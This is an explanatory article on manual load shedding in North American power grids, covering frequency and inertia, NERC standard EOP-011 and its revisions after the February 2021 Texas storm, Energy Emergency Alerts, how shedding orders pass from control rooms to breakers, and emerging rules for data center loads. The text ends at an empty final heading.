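# Manual load shedding under NERC emergency standards and who carries it out

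## What is manual load shedding, and why would an operator cut power on purpose?

In manual load shedding, the people who run a power grid deliberately disconnect electricity customers. "Load" is the industry's word for both demand and the customers who create it. Operators shed load when demand exceeds what power stations and lines can deliver and milder remedies have run out. They usually cut whole neighborhood circuits for a while, then restore those and cut others, so the public mostly knows the practice as rolling blackouts or rotating outages.

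In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the mandatory standards for manual load shedding, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, approves them. The largest controlled load shed in the country's history came in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas and the south-central states. Operators there cut a combined 23,418 megawatts (MW), according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). For scale, the record winter demand of the whole Texas grid was then 69,871 MW.

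During manual load shedding, operators switch off working circuits. They do this because of how an alternating-current grid behaves when supply runs short.

### Supply, demand and 60 Hz

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generators must constantly supply as much as customers use and the lines lose. North America has four large grids, or interconnections: the Eastern, the Western, Quebec, and Texas, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. Within each one, the conventional generators all turn in step, so NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) treats an interconnection as one large machine, with frequency as its speed. Frequency is the number of cycles the current completes each second, and the North American target is 60 hertz (Hz). It rises when generators supply more than customers draw and falls when they supply less, so operators can use it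 to tell whether supply and demand are balanced across the whole grid.

The slowing is itself a source of power for a few seconds. If a large plant fails, customers go on drawing the same amount, and the missing energy comes out of the spinning rotors of the plants that remain. Engineers call this inertia. How fast the frequency falls at first depends on the size of the deficit and on the kinetic energy in all those rotors:

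df/dt = f₀ × deficit / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Here f₀ is the starting frequency, 60 Hz, and df/dt is how much the frequency drops per second. The 2 appears because the energy of a spinning body grows with the square of its speed, so a rotor that loses 2 percent of its energy slows by about 1 percent.

On a grid whose rotors store 200,000 megawatt-seconds (MW·s) of energy, a deficit of 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear unit, drains half a percent of that energy each second. Before any generator responds, rotor speed therefore falls by a quarter of a percent per second, which lowers the grid's 60 Hz frequency by 0.15 Hz each second.

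A store of 200,000 MW·s is plausible for Texas. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018, revised 2024) lists yearly lows since 2013 that range from 109,000 to 152,000 MW·s. ERCOT treats 100,000 MW·s as the minimum for safe operation. At that level, losing the two largest units in Texas together (2,805 MW) would make frequency fall at an initial rate of about 0.84 Hz per second by the formula above. The actual fall would be somewhat steeper because the system would also lose the failed units' kinetic energy, which the version of the formula in NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and Bulk Power System Reliability Needs* (2020) subtracts.

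Two Texas outages show how the inertia of heavy spinning machines affects how fast frequency falls. One removed 890 MW of generation when demand was about 49,000 MW. The other removed 837 MW when demand was about 24,000 MW and far fewer of these machines were turning. FERC and NERC found that frequency fell more than twice as fast in the second case. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries don't add this kind of inertia, but they can respond electronically much faster than a steam valve can. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) argue in *Inertia and the Power Grid* that this faster response reduces the amount of inertia a grid needs.

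### What happens before anyone sheds load

Frequency falls at 0.15 Hz per second only for the first moments. As it drops, electric motors turn more slowly and draw less power, which slows the fall. Planners have traditionally assumed that a 1 percent drop in frequency reduces demand by 1 to 1.5 percent. Then the generators' speed controls, called governors, open valves to let in more steam when the shafts slow. Denholm and colleagues compare a governor to a car's cruise control. Conventional plants typically begin this response after about 3.5 seconds. By then, frequency in the worked example would have dropped about half a hertz if nothing faster had helped.

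Governors stop frequency from falling further but do not bring it back to 60 Hz. The grid operator's computers do that by sending new output targets to generators over the next one to ten minutes. Human operators then make slower decisions, such as starting more plants or calling on customers who have agreed to use less power.

All of the supply-side steps need spare capacity. If every available plant is already at full output, neither the governors nor the computers can raise it further, and the operator can adjust only demand. FERC and NERC place manual load shedding in the slowest stage of frequency control and describe its purpose as restoring reserves. An operator may therefore order a cut while frequency is still close to 60 Hz and no customers have lost power. The cut frees some generating capacity so that the grid can survive the next plant failure.

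### How low frequency becomes a blackout

If operators let the frequency fall instead of cutting power, the whole system could collapse. NERC notes that in a grid without governor action, the frequency would fall until motors slowed enough to restore the balance, but that balance point could be too low for the system to reach intact.

Running at the wrong speed can damage a power plant, so plants have relays (automatic switches) that disconnect them when frequency stays low for too long. In a filing with FERC, NERC (2019) warned that such disconnections could lead to widespread blackouts. The Texas rules in force in 2021 required a generator to stay connected for at least nine minutes at 59.4 Hz, 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz and two seconds at 58.0 Hz, but allowed it to disconnect immediately at 57.5 Hz. In the early hours of February 15, 2021, Texas operators were trying to raise the frequency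 before the nine-minute limit ran out.

Each generator that trips makes the frequency fall faster for the rest, because it increases the power deficit and removes stored kinetic energy. Suppose two more 1,000 MW units trip in the worked example, taking 10,000 MW·s of kinetic energy with them. The deficit is now 3,000 MW against a store of 190,000 MW·s, and the rate of fall rises from 0.15 to 0.47 Hz per second. The lower frequency then trips more units. Engineers call an uncontrolled chain of losses like this "cascading." Overloaded transmission lines can also start one, because each line that fails shifts its power onto neighboring lines.

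Recovery from a full collapse is slow because most power plants need outside electricity to start. Operators have to rebuild the grid outward from the few "black start" units that can start alone. The blackout of August 14, 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Operators shed load to avoid an outage on that scale, accepting a smaller one in places that utilities have chosen.

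### Manual shedding and its relatives

Customers can lose grid power in several other ways that look much the same to them. These differ in what triggers the outage, what opens the circuit and whether the customer agreed to it.

| Type | Trigger | What opens the circuit | Did the customer agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual load shedding | An operator's decision, usually in a shortage | Utility staff, from a control room or on site | No |
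| Underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) | Frequency falls to a set level | A relay | No |
| Undervoltage load shedding (UVLS) | Local voltage falls to a set level | A relay | No |
| Voluntary demand response | A request, a price or a frequency level | The customer, or a relay the customer has accepted | Yes |
| Uncontrolled blackout | A cascade of failures | Protective equipment, in no planned order | No |

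Underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) is automatic because operators can't respond quickly enough to a sudden loss of generation. If frequency fell from 60 Hz at 0.15 Hz per second, it would reach 59.3 Hz in under five seconds. The systems that collect grid data for control rooms typically take two to six seconds to complete one round of readings. A UFLS relay typically acts within half a second of frequency reaching its threshold. In 2021, the Texas program required relays to drop at least 5 percent of load at 59.3 Hz, 15 percent in total by 58.9 Hz, and 25 percent in total by 58.5 Hz.

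Manual shedding suits the opposite case, a shortage that builds over minutes and may last for hours or days. An operator can size the cut to the shortage and move it from one group of customers to another. But the two methods draw on the same stock of circuits. If an operator has already switched off a circuit by hand, a UFLS relay on it has nothing left to drop, and the automatic safety net is that much weaker. After the 2021 storm FERC and NERC recommended that utilities keep the two sets of circuits separate and use the UFLS circuits for manual cuts only as a last resort. (NERC's emergency operations standard, EOP-011, deals with this overlap.)

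UVLS addresses a more local problem. In steady operation, frequency is the same across an interconnection, but voltage varies from place to place, and one city's voltage can start to collapse while the grid as a whole has plenty of generation. Dropping some load in that city lets the voltage recover. Operators sometimes shed load manually for the same reason, or to relieve an overloaded line. In those cases the location of the cut matters as much as its size, whereas in a grid-wide shortage, cutting a megawatt helps about equally anywhere.

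Demand response can use the same hardware as UFLS. In 2020 ERCOT could draw on more than 300 sites, many of them petrochemical plants and other heavy industry, with relays that trip within half a second if frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. NERC put their combined size at about 4,200 MW. These relays act before the first UFLS step, and the sites' owners voluntarily sell the interruption to ERCOT as a reserve service.

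Everyone else is "firm load", the demand a utility is obliged to serve. The definition that FERC and NERC use makes an exception for times "when system reliability is threatened or during emergency conditions". Manual load shedding here means using that exception to cut power to firm load.

### Who runs the grid, and under whose rules

NERC's standards assign duties to types of organization, and four of these matter most for load shedding.

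- The **reliability coordinator** has the widest view of a region's grid and the highest operating authority over it. Only the reliability coordinator may declare an Energy Emergency Alert, a three-level declaration of supply shortage.
- The **balancing authority** keeps supply and demand equal within its area from moment to moment, mainly by telling generators to raise or lower their output.
- The **transmission operator** runs the high-voltage network in its area, and can order load shedding or carry it out.
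- The **distribution provider** owns the local lines and breakers between that network and the customers.

One organization can hold several of these roles. ERCOT is both the reliability coordinator and the only balancing authority for its grid, and it shares the transmission operator's duties with the Texas utilities that own the lines.

These duties became legally binding because of the 2003 blackout. Until then NERC was a voluntary industry council whose rules had no legal force. The joint American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout called for mandatory and enforceable standards with government oversight, as ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) recorded. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), NERC develops and enforces the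 standards, while FERC oversees NERC and must approve each standard before it takes effect in the United States. FERC does not write standards itself, but it can order NERC to develop or change one. In March 2007 it approved the first 83 standards, out of 107 that NERC had filed. Section 215 covers all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, including city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives that mostly escape FERC's economic regulation. It excludes facilities used in local distribution, which FERC describes as the states' responsibility. The standards also bind ERCOT, although FERC does not regulate most Texas electricity rates because the ERCOT grid lies inside one state and has only limited ties to its neighbors. NERC and Texas RE, which enforces the standards in the ERCOT region, trace one standard written for that grid to an instruction in FERC's 2007 order.

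## What do the NERC standards require?

NERC's main rules on manual load shedding are in its standard *EOP-011-4*, "Emergency Operations". FERC approved it in February 2024, and it took effect on October 1 of that year. "EOP" stands for emergency preparedness and operations, and the last digit is the version number. The standard has eight requirements, R1 to R8, and an attachment that defines the three levels of Energy Emergency Alert.

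EOP-011 is mostly about planning. It requires grid operators to write a plan for handling emergencies, have another organization check it, and follow it when an emergency occurs. The standard lists the subjects that a plan must cover but leaves most of the content to the utility, and it has no rule for which neighborhood loses power first.

### The transmission operator's plan (R1)

R1 requires each transmission operator to "develop, maintain, and implement" one or more plans for emergencies in its area. The duty to implement means that an operator with an excellent plan would still be in breach if it didn't follow the plan.

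The plan must identify who activates it and describe how the operator will notify its reliability coordinator, cancel or recall planned outages of lines and power plants, reconfigure the network, request changes in generators' output, and shed load. These steps run roughly from mild to harsh, but R1 does not require an operator to finish one before starting the next, which matters when an overloaded line leaves only minutes to act.

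Part 1.2.5 covers load shedding, and a plan must include five provisions under it:

- **Speed (1.2.5.1).** The operator can carry out manual shedding in a timeframe adequate for the emergency.
- **Critical loads (1.2.5.2).** The circuits chosen for shedding overlap as little as possible with those that serve designated critical loads.
- **Automatic circuits (1.2.5.3).** The circuits chosen for manual shedding overlap as little as possible with those on UFLS or UVLS relays.
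- **Limited use of automatic circuits (1.2.5.4).** The operator uses UFLS or UVLS circuits for manual cuts only when system conditions warrant it.
- **Gas facilities (1.2.5.5).** The operator identifies and prioritizes the natural gas facilities that are essential to the bulk electric system, which is roughly the network at 100 kilovolts (kV) and above with the plants that feed it.

These provisions leave a lot of room for judgment. They don't define an adequate timeframe in minutes. "As little as possible" has to permit some overlap, because a utility can run out of other circuits. Suppose a utility has 1,000 MW of demand, with 250 MW on UFLS relays and another 350 MW on circuits that serve critical loads. That leaves 400 MW for manual cuts. If its share of a shortage is 450 MW, it must cut the remaining 50 MW from one of the protected groups, and part 1.2.5.4 lets it use the UFLS circuits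 in that situation.

Part 1.2.5.2 also does not list critical loads. Gas facilities are the only kind of customer that R1 names. Utilities and states set the criteria for whether hospitals, water plants and other customers count as critical.

### The balancing authority's plan (R2)

R2 requires a similar plan from each balancing authority, but only for shortages of generating capacity or energy. The plan covers generators' fuel supplies, public appeals to save power, cuts in the utilities' own consumption, and interruptions to customers who have agreed to them. It also covers requests to government agencies to start their own energy-saving programs. EOP-011 contains no procedure for a government official to order load shedding.

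A balancing authority generally cannot disconnect customers itself, so part 2.2.9 requires its plan to have transmission operators shed load under their own R1 plans.

Part 2.2.8 now requires the balancing authority's plan to exclude critical gas facilities from interruptible load and demand response during extreme cold. The 2021 storm exposed the risk of including them. Some gas producers and pipelines had joined programs that paid them to use less electricity in a shortage. When they cut their use in very cold weather, they can reduce the fuel supply to gas-fired power plants and deepen the shortage.

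### Review and notification (R3 to R5)

Under R3, the reliability coordinator reviews both kinds of plan within 30 days of receiving them. It checks whether each plan is compatible with those of neighboring operators and whether the plans together could endanger the wider grid. For example, two neighbors might both be counting on the same imported power. R4 requires the operators to fix any risk the coordinator finds and resubmit the plan by a date the coordinator sets.

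This review is about coordination. R3 does not direct the coordinator to judge whether an operator has spread outages fairly among customers or had good reasons for putting one circuit ahead of another.

R5 applies once an emergency has begun. A reliability coordinator that learns of the emergency from an operator in its area must notify the other operators there and the neighboring reliability coordinators within 30 minutes.

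### Energy Emergency Alerts (R6 and Attachment 1)

R6 requires the reliability coordinator to declare an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) when a balancing authority in its area faces a potential or actual energy shortage. Attachment 1 defines the alert levels, which depend on contingency reserve, the spare capacity that a balancing authority must hold to cover the sudden loss of a large plant or import line.

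| Level | Short description | Condition of the balancing authority |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All available generation is in use | It is meeting demand but is worried about keeping its required reserve |
| EEA 2 | Load management is in effect | It can't meet its expected energy needs and has activated its emergency plan, but still has the minimum reserve |
| EEA 3 | Interruption of firm load is imminent or in progress | It can't maintain the minimum reserve |

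In a hypothetical case, a balancing authority has 42,000 MW available and must keep 1,500 MW in reserve. When demand reaches 40,400 MW, it has 1,600 MW to spare, and the reliability coordinator declares Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) 1. Demand is heading for 41,000 MW, which would leave too little reserve, so the balancing authority has interruptible customers cut their use by 800 MW. This holds demand to 40,200 MW and leaves 1,800 MW to spare, and the alert level rises to EEA 2. When a 900 MW plant then fails, spare capacity drops to 900 MW and the coordinator declares EEA 3.

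No firm customer has lost power yet in this example. Cutting 600 MW of firm load would restore the full reserve, but EOP-011 does not set a reserve level at which cutting must start. An EEA 3 can therefore begin and end without any rotating outages. Operators can also shed load for an overloaded line or a local voltage problem without any alert.

Only the reliability coordinator can declare an alert, either on its own initiative or at a balancing authority's request. In Texas, ERCOT holds both roles, so the organization facing the shortage also declares the alert.

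The coordinator may go straight to whichever level fits the situation. A sudden loss of several plants can take a grid from normal operation to EEA 3 in one step. Attachment 1 requires a balancing authority to use all available resources before it requests EEA 3. Every generator that can start within the timeframe of the emergency must be running, and the balancing authority must have activated its demand-side programs as far as its contracts allow. A plant that needs eight hours to start therefore doesn't prevent an EEA 3 when the shortage is ten minutes away. The requirement also applies only to the balancing authority's request, and the coordinator can act without one.

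During EEA 2 and EEA 3, the balancing authority must update the coordinator at least every hour. When the balancing authority can again meet its demand and reserve requirements, it asks the coordinator to end the alert.

### The local utilities' plans (R7 and R8)

Transmission operators often depend on other companies to disconnect customers. R7 requires each transmission operator to identify these companies every year and notify them that they must help. The companies are distribution providers, transmission owners, and "UFLS-only" distribution providers, which are small utilities that come under NERC's rules only because they take part in automatic load shedding.

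R8 requires every company that receives such a notice to write, maintain and carry out its own load-shedding plan. The plan must contain the same five provisions as part 1.2.5, and the company must give it to the transmission operator for review.

The provisions on manual shedding in the transmission operators' and balancing authorities' plans have applied since October 1, 2024, according to *Standards Update*, a presentation for Texas RE (Coyne, 2026). Companies have 30 months to comply with R8, the provisions on critical gas facilities, and those that extend the plans to UFLS and UVLS, all of which become enforceable on April 1, 2027. Provisions reflecting some of the main lessons of 2021 will therefore not be binding until after the next winter peak.

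NERC said the delay was needed because electric and gas companies would have to communicate extensively to work out which gas facilities were critical and how to treat them in each shedding scheme. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) "strongly encouraged" anyone who could comply earlier to do so, but this encouragement has no legal force.

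### How the rules changed after 2021

Before EOP-011, load shedding had its own standard, NERC's *Standard EOP-003-2 — Load Shedding Plans* (2010). Its first requirement was blunter than anything in the present text. An operator that had tried every other remedy and still lacked generation or transmission capacity had to shed customers' load rather than risk an uncontrolled failure of the grid. The standard also required a plan for manual shedding and the ability to carry it out in an adequate timeframe, a phrase that remains in every later version.

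NERC's *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, which FERC approved in 2015, merged EOP-003 with two other emergency standards. It replaced the direct command to shed load with a duty to have a plan and implement it. The duty to obey another operator's instruction to shed load comes from other standards. One sentence, part 1.2.5, covered manual shedding and required the plan to be quick enough and to minimize overlap with automatic shedding. During the drafting, NERC (2014) added "operator-controlled" before "manual Load shedding" in response to industry comments.

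Version 1 was in force until FERC replaced it in April 2023, so Texas utilities already had a duty to minimize overlap with automatic load shedding when the February 2021 storm hit. But the single clause imposing that duty did not specify how far they had to go or when they could use the automatic circuits anyway. Version 1 also had no provisions for critical customers, and it applied only to reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators. So a distribution company could own the breakers a plan depended on and have no duty under EOP-011.

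Version 2 did little about this. It was a response to an earlier cold spell, in January 2018, and mainly added a requirement that power plants prepare for winter. NERC finished it within months of the 2021 storm, before FERC and NERC had reported on their joint inquiry.

The inquiry's recommendations on load shedding entered the standard in two stages. Version 3, which FERC approved in February 2023, split up the single sentence of part 1.2.5 to address overlap with circuits used for automatic load shedding separately from overlap with critical loads. It also limited the use of those automatic circuits for manual load shedding. Version 4 added the gas provisions, included UFLS and UVLS in the same plans, and extended the standard to local utilities.

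Version 3 never took effect. NERC had moved the winter rules for power plants out of version 3 and into a new standard, EOP-012, and FERC kept version 2 in force until the scope of EOP-012 was settled. By then version 4 was ready to replace versions 2 and 3.

Gas received so much attention because cutting power to a gas field or compressor station may leave nearby power plants without fuel, which forces the grid operator to order more cuts. The inquiry found that problems with gas supply were the second largest cause of power plant outages in the storm. In its order, FERC describes version 4 as a way to stop load shedding from making the shortage worse. Nobody filed protests or comments on the proposal.

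Each utility decides for itself which gas facilities are essential, though. FERC called this a "flexible approach" and noted that a utility could, for example, send criteria to gas companies so that they can identify their own critical sites. A utility with poor criteria could still have a plan that formally complies.

### Penalties

Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, NERC can penalize companies that violate EOP-011, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can also enforce the standards independently. NERC delegates monitoring to six regional bodies, such as Texas RE, which do much of the daily work. The Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, which FERC adjusts for inflation, and in 2025 the maximum was about $1.58 million. Actual penalties are usually far lower because the Act requires them to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take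 account of the company's efforts to remedy it.

To help set penalties, NERC gives each requirement a "violation risk factor", based on how much harm a breach could do to the grid, and grades each breach by severity. R1 has had a high risk factor since version 1. Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* describes version 4 as a current enforcement priority.

Auditors look largely at documents. To show compliance with R2, for example, a balancing authority produces a dated plan, proof that its reliability coordinator reviewed it, and records of later revisions. After a real emergency, operator logs and voice recordings can show whether the company followed the plan. This evidence works well for catching a company that has no plan or ignored the one it had, but much less well for judging the plan's quality.

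### Is there a newer version?

According to the project list in Coyne's presentation, NERC had no revision of EOP-011 out for comment or ballot in late August 2026. The presentation's list of FERC-approved standards that had not yet taken effect did not include a fifth version of EOP-011.

NERC has instead been writing separate standards for data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which it calls "computational loads". In March 2026, a NERC working group published *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), which judged the existing standards inadequate for very large new customers. The group argued that the rules were written when most big customers behaved differently, and that the companies already under NERC's rules could not manage some of the risks. It recommended registering new types of entity. In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s)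 Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file a first set of standards by December 31, 2026, and a workplan for more by March 1, 2027.

NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) opened the drafts for comment in August. Three of them are new:

- CLO-001 covers connection studies and the data that planners need for their models.
- CLO-002 covers operating data and communications.
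- CLO-003 covers protective equipment and the recording of disturbances.

EOP-011 binds the utilities that supply a data center but puts no duties on the data center as a customer. According to *NERC Computational Load Update*, Meier's (2026) summary for ERCOT, the three draft standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. None of the three would specify how to choose customers for load shedding, but CLO-002 would make an important change by requiring data center owners to comply with operating instructions from grid operators.

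The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards are not binding until FERC approves them.

The most urgent item for the next round is NERC's effort to require data centers to stay connected through grid disturbances, which is almost the reverse of load shedding. On July 22, 2026, about 3.8 gigawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid of Dominion, a Virginia utility, after a fault that the utility's equipment had cleared normally. A sudden loss of demand on that scale pushes frequency up. Meier expected work on the requirements to continue into 2027.

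NERC has so far issued advice rather than requirements on load shedding for large customers. Its 2026 guideline on these customers includes recommendations on load shedding and on restoring the grid after a blackout. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* describes the guideline as a voluntary, temporary measure while NERC updates its standards.

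### What EOP-011 leaves open

EOP-011 does not limit how long a circuit may stay off or set an interval for rotating outages. A plan that kept the same neighborhoods dark for two days could satisfy R1 if the operator had no better circuits to shut off, and perhaps even if it did. The standard also has no formula for dividing load shedding among utilities. When a grid operator orders 1,000 MW of load shedding, regional rules or agreements determine each utility's share.

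MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability* describes how transmission operators respond to shedding orders in the territory of the Midwest Reliability Organization, another of NERC's regional bodies. Many have to disconnect load at the transmission or sub-transmission level, which means switching off higher-voltage lines that may each supply a whole town. Others can switch off individual distribution circuits, which lets them choose much more precisely which customers lose power. EOP-011 allows both methods, as long as the operator's plan takes account of critical loads and automatic shedding.

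Apart from protecting critical loads, EOP-011 does not rank customers, whether they are homes, shops, factories or data centers. It allows a transmission operator to put a data center's circuit first on its load-shedding list but does not require it to. Any rule against singling out one customer would have to come from elsewhere, such as state regulation, the utility's tariff or other parts of the Federal Power Act.

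## Who gives the order, and who opens the breaker?

The organizations that decide how much load to shed usually own no breakers. ERCOT, for example, owns no power lines, so when it orders 1,000 MW of load shedding, staff at other companies disconnect the customers. A typical order passes through at least two control rooms. Operators in the first decide how many megawatts to shed, and dispatchers in the second choose which customers to disconnect.

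### From the control room to the street

Most orders start with the reliability coordinator or the balancing authority. MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)*, by managers from a regional grid operator and two utilities, describes the usual sequence in the Midwest and Great Plains. The regional operator models the affected area in real time to find how much load to cut in total, then divides that amount among the utilities by fixed percentages. It sends each utility its share through an electronic system that sounds an alert, and the utility confirms receipt.

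If one utility's share of a 1,000 MW total is 12 percent, its control room receives an order to shed 120 MW. This order is an Operating Instruction, NERC's term for a command to change or preserve the state of the grid's equipment. A discussion of possible remedies doesn't count as an Operating Instruction.

For the next step, many utilities have software that lists each circuit in the load-shedding plan, its status, and the megawatts it is carrying at that moment. The live figures matter because a feeder that carries 8 MW on a cold evening may carry half as much at midday, and one that a storm has already knocked out carries nothing. If the available feeders carry about 8 MW each, the dispatcher needs 15 of them.

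The dispatcher selects the feeders and confirms the choice on screen. The command travels over the utility's remote-control network to the substations, where each breaker pulls its contacts apart and stops the current in a fraction of a second. Everyone on those feeders loses power at once. If a breaker has no remote control, the dispatcher has to send a crew to open it. A transmission operator that doesn't run the local lines may have to pass the order to a distribution provider, which adds a third control room to the chain.

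The utility then reports how much load it actually shed, and the regional operator adds up the reports to check the total. If the 15 feeders yielded only 112 MW, the dispatcher is 8 MW short and opens one more breaker. Cutting far more than needed leaves customers without power for no benefit, and MRO says the amount should be as close to the need as possible. In a long shortage, the software can rotate the outage among circuits at a set interval.

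A transmission operator can also order load shedding. NERC's *TOP-001-6*, the standard on transmission operations, requires transmission operators to assess the state of their networks at least every 30 minutes and to act when they find a limit exceeded. If an overload could start a cascade, the standard also forbids the operator to stay over the limit for longer than a set time. If changing the output of power plants won't relieve the line soon enough, the operator can shed load without waiting for an instruction. It must tell its reliability coordinator and any neighbors it knows are affected by the emergency.

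A transmission operator can ask others under the same reliability coordinator for help. They must help if they can, but only if the requesting operator has already carried out its own comparable emergency procedures. An operator that has spared its own customers therefore can't insist that a neighbor shed load.

### The duty to obey

The current EOP-011 requires plans for load shedding, but the authority to order it comes from TOP-001 and NERC's *IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination*. Both standards begin with a duty to act. Reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators must each protect reliability in their own areas, either by acting directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. An operator who foresaw a collapse and did nothing would violate this duty.

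The two standards then specify who must obey whom.

| Who issues the instruction | Who must comply | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Balancing authorities, transmission operators, generator operators, distribution providers | IRO-001, R2 |
| Balancing authority | Transmission operators, generator operators, distribution providers | TOP-001, R5 |
| Transmission operator | Balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers | TOP-001, R3 |

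A balancing authority and a transmission operator can thus command each other, and TOP-001 does not rank them. If their instructions conflict, the reliability coordinator can decide between them because its instructions bind both. Neither standard gives government officials a role in this chain of command.

A company may refuse an instruction if it can't physically carry it out, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The standards give no examples, but some are easy to think of:

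- **Physical impossibility.** The breaker has jammed, or the remote-control link is down and no crew can reach the substation.
- **Safety.** The instruction is to restore power to a line while a crew is working on it.
- **Equipment.** The breaker has lost the gas that lets it interrupt current, so opening it under load could destroy it.
- **Regulatory or statutory requirements.** A state rule forbids the utility to disconnect the customers in question.

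The legal grounds rarely matter for an ordinary shedding order, because a dispatcher who has to shed 120 MW can skip a feeder that state rules protect and use another. A conflict arises only if the order specifies the circuit, as an order to disconnect one chosen facility would.

Cost, unfairness to customers and doubts about the forecast are not grounds for refusing the order, and neither standard requires the issuer to give a reason. A dispatcher who thinks 120 MW is too much must still shed it and dispute the amount afterward.

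IRO-001 requires a company that can't comply with an instruction to tell the reliability coordinator as soon as it recognizes the problem, since the coordinator may need to find the missing megawatts elsewhere within minutes. If the company refused on safety, equipment or legal grounds, under TOP-001 it should give auditors a copy of the requirement that the instruction would have violated, and a dispatcher's sense that the order was improper would not be enough.

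NERC sorts violations of its standards into four severity levels, from lower to severe. For IRO-001 it uses only the severe level, which applies both to refusing an order without justification and to failing to report that compliance is impossible.

### Repeating the order back

NERC's *COM-002-4*, the standard on operators' communications, requires a three-step exchange when one person gives another an oral Operating Instruction during an emergency, because spoken instructions can be misheard ("fifteen" sounds a lot like "fifty"). The issuer states the instruction. The receiver repeats it, though not necessarily word for word, or asks to hear it again. The issuer then confirms that the repetition was right or gives the instruction again. If the receiver doesn't answer or doesn't understand, the issuer has to try something else, such as calling another utility.

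This routine addresses a known cause of accidents. NERC's *Project 2007-02, COM-003-1*, a background paper for an earlier draft of the communication rules, cites a review in which the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, examined nearly 400 switching mishaps at electric utilities. Communication failures accounted for roughly 19 percent of the errors, which included unintended loss of load, safety breaches and damaged equipment.

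COM-002 is stricter in an emergency than in normal operation. Normally, it mainly requires grid operators to have written protocols, train their staff in them, check how well staff follow them and correct lapses. During an emergency, a single failure to repeat an instruction back can be a violation.

When one operator addresses many companies at once, as on a hotline call, it has to verify only that at least one of them received the message. A utility could therefore miss its share of a shedding order without the operator breaking the rule, although the shortfall should show up when the utilities report how many megawatts they shed. Electronic systems reduce this risk because each recipient has to confirm separately.

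NERC's personnel standard, PER-003, requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education. A dispatcher at a purely local utility does not need one, even though that dispatcher may be the person who opens the breakers. However, COM-002 requires the utility to train its dispatchers before they first receive an oral Operating Instruction.

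Utilities rehearse load shedding in regular drills and on simulators. MRO credits this practice for how quickly companies in its region responded to the February 2021 storm, though this is the industry's assessment of its own work. MRO acknowledges that the storm gave considerable warning. It expects drills to help as much in a sudden emergency but gives no example of one.

### Three regional arrangements

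Regional grid operators differ in how they send an order and in which NERC roles they hold. The table compares ERCOT with the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, and PJM, which runs it in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia.

| Regional operator | What it specifies | How it sends the order | Who carries it out |
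|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | A total in megawatts, which transmission operators divide by fixed shares | A hotline call to the transmission operators | Transmission operators and the local utilities they represent |
| MISO | An amount for each utility in the affected area | An electronic message that the utility confirms | Local utilities |
| PJM | An amount and an area | A group call, normally after an earlier warning | Transmission owners and local utilities |

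PJM calls the practice "manual load dump". Its warning gives utilities time to bring in staff and check their circuit lists before PJM orders any cut. PJM is also the registered transmission operator for its region, whereas ERCOT shares that role with Texas utilities. A PJM utility that opens breakers on PJM's order may therefore be acting as a distribution provider under NERC's standards and as a transmission owner under its agreements with PJM.

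In all three regions, the local utility normally picks the circuits. One reason is that the regional operator has little need to control where power is cut in a grid-wide shortage. Another is that the operator knows much less than the utility about the customers. Its models cover the high-voltage network and may represent a substation as a single block of demand, while the utility knows which of the substation's feeders serves a hospital.

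This division of labor weakens when the problem is local. To relieve an overloaded line, the regional operator has to specify where to cut load, and only a few substations may be in the right place. If one of them serves a single large data center, an order that specifies only an area and an amount could still leave the utility little choice about whom to disconnect.

### Who can be commanded?

Ordinary customers, such as households, factories and data centers, never receive an Operating Instruction, because TOP-001 applies only to balancing authorities, transmission operators, generator operators and distribution providers. A company that also runs a large power plant may have to obey instructions about the plant, but not about its own use of electricity.

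The gap comes more from NERC's registration rules than from the Federal Power Act, whose section 215 covers users of the grid. In practice, NERC's standards bind only the companies on its compliance registry. In an April document about a planned alert on data centers, NERC (2026) acknowledged that its existing criteria did not cover the companies behind these loads. The alert set out actions on matters such as modeling, monitoring and control for NERC to promote while it wrote binding rules.

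A data center outside the registry can still have its power cut. The utility owns the breaker on its side of the connection and can open it without the customer's help or consent. But under NERC's standards, the grid operator can't make the customer itself act. It can have the utility cut a 300 MW data center to zero, but it can't order the site to drop to 180 MW and keep its most important computers running. To get a partial cut today, the operator needs the customer's agreement, a contract or tariff that requires one, or a state rule.

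### What registration would change

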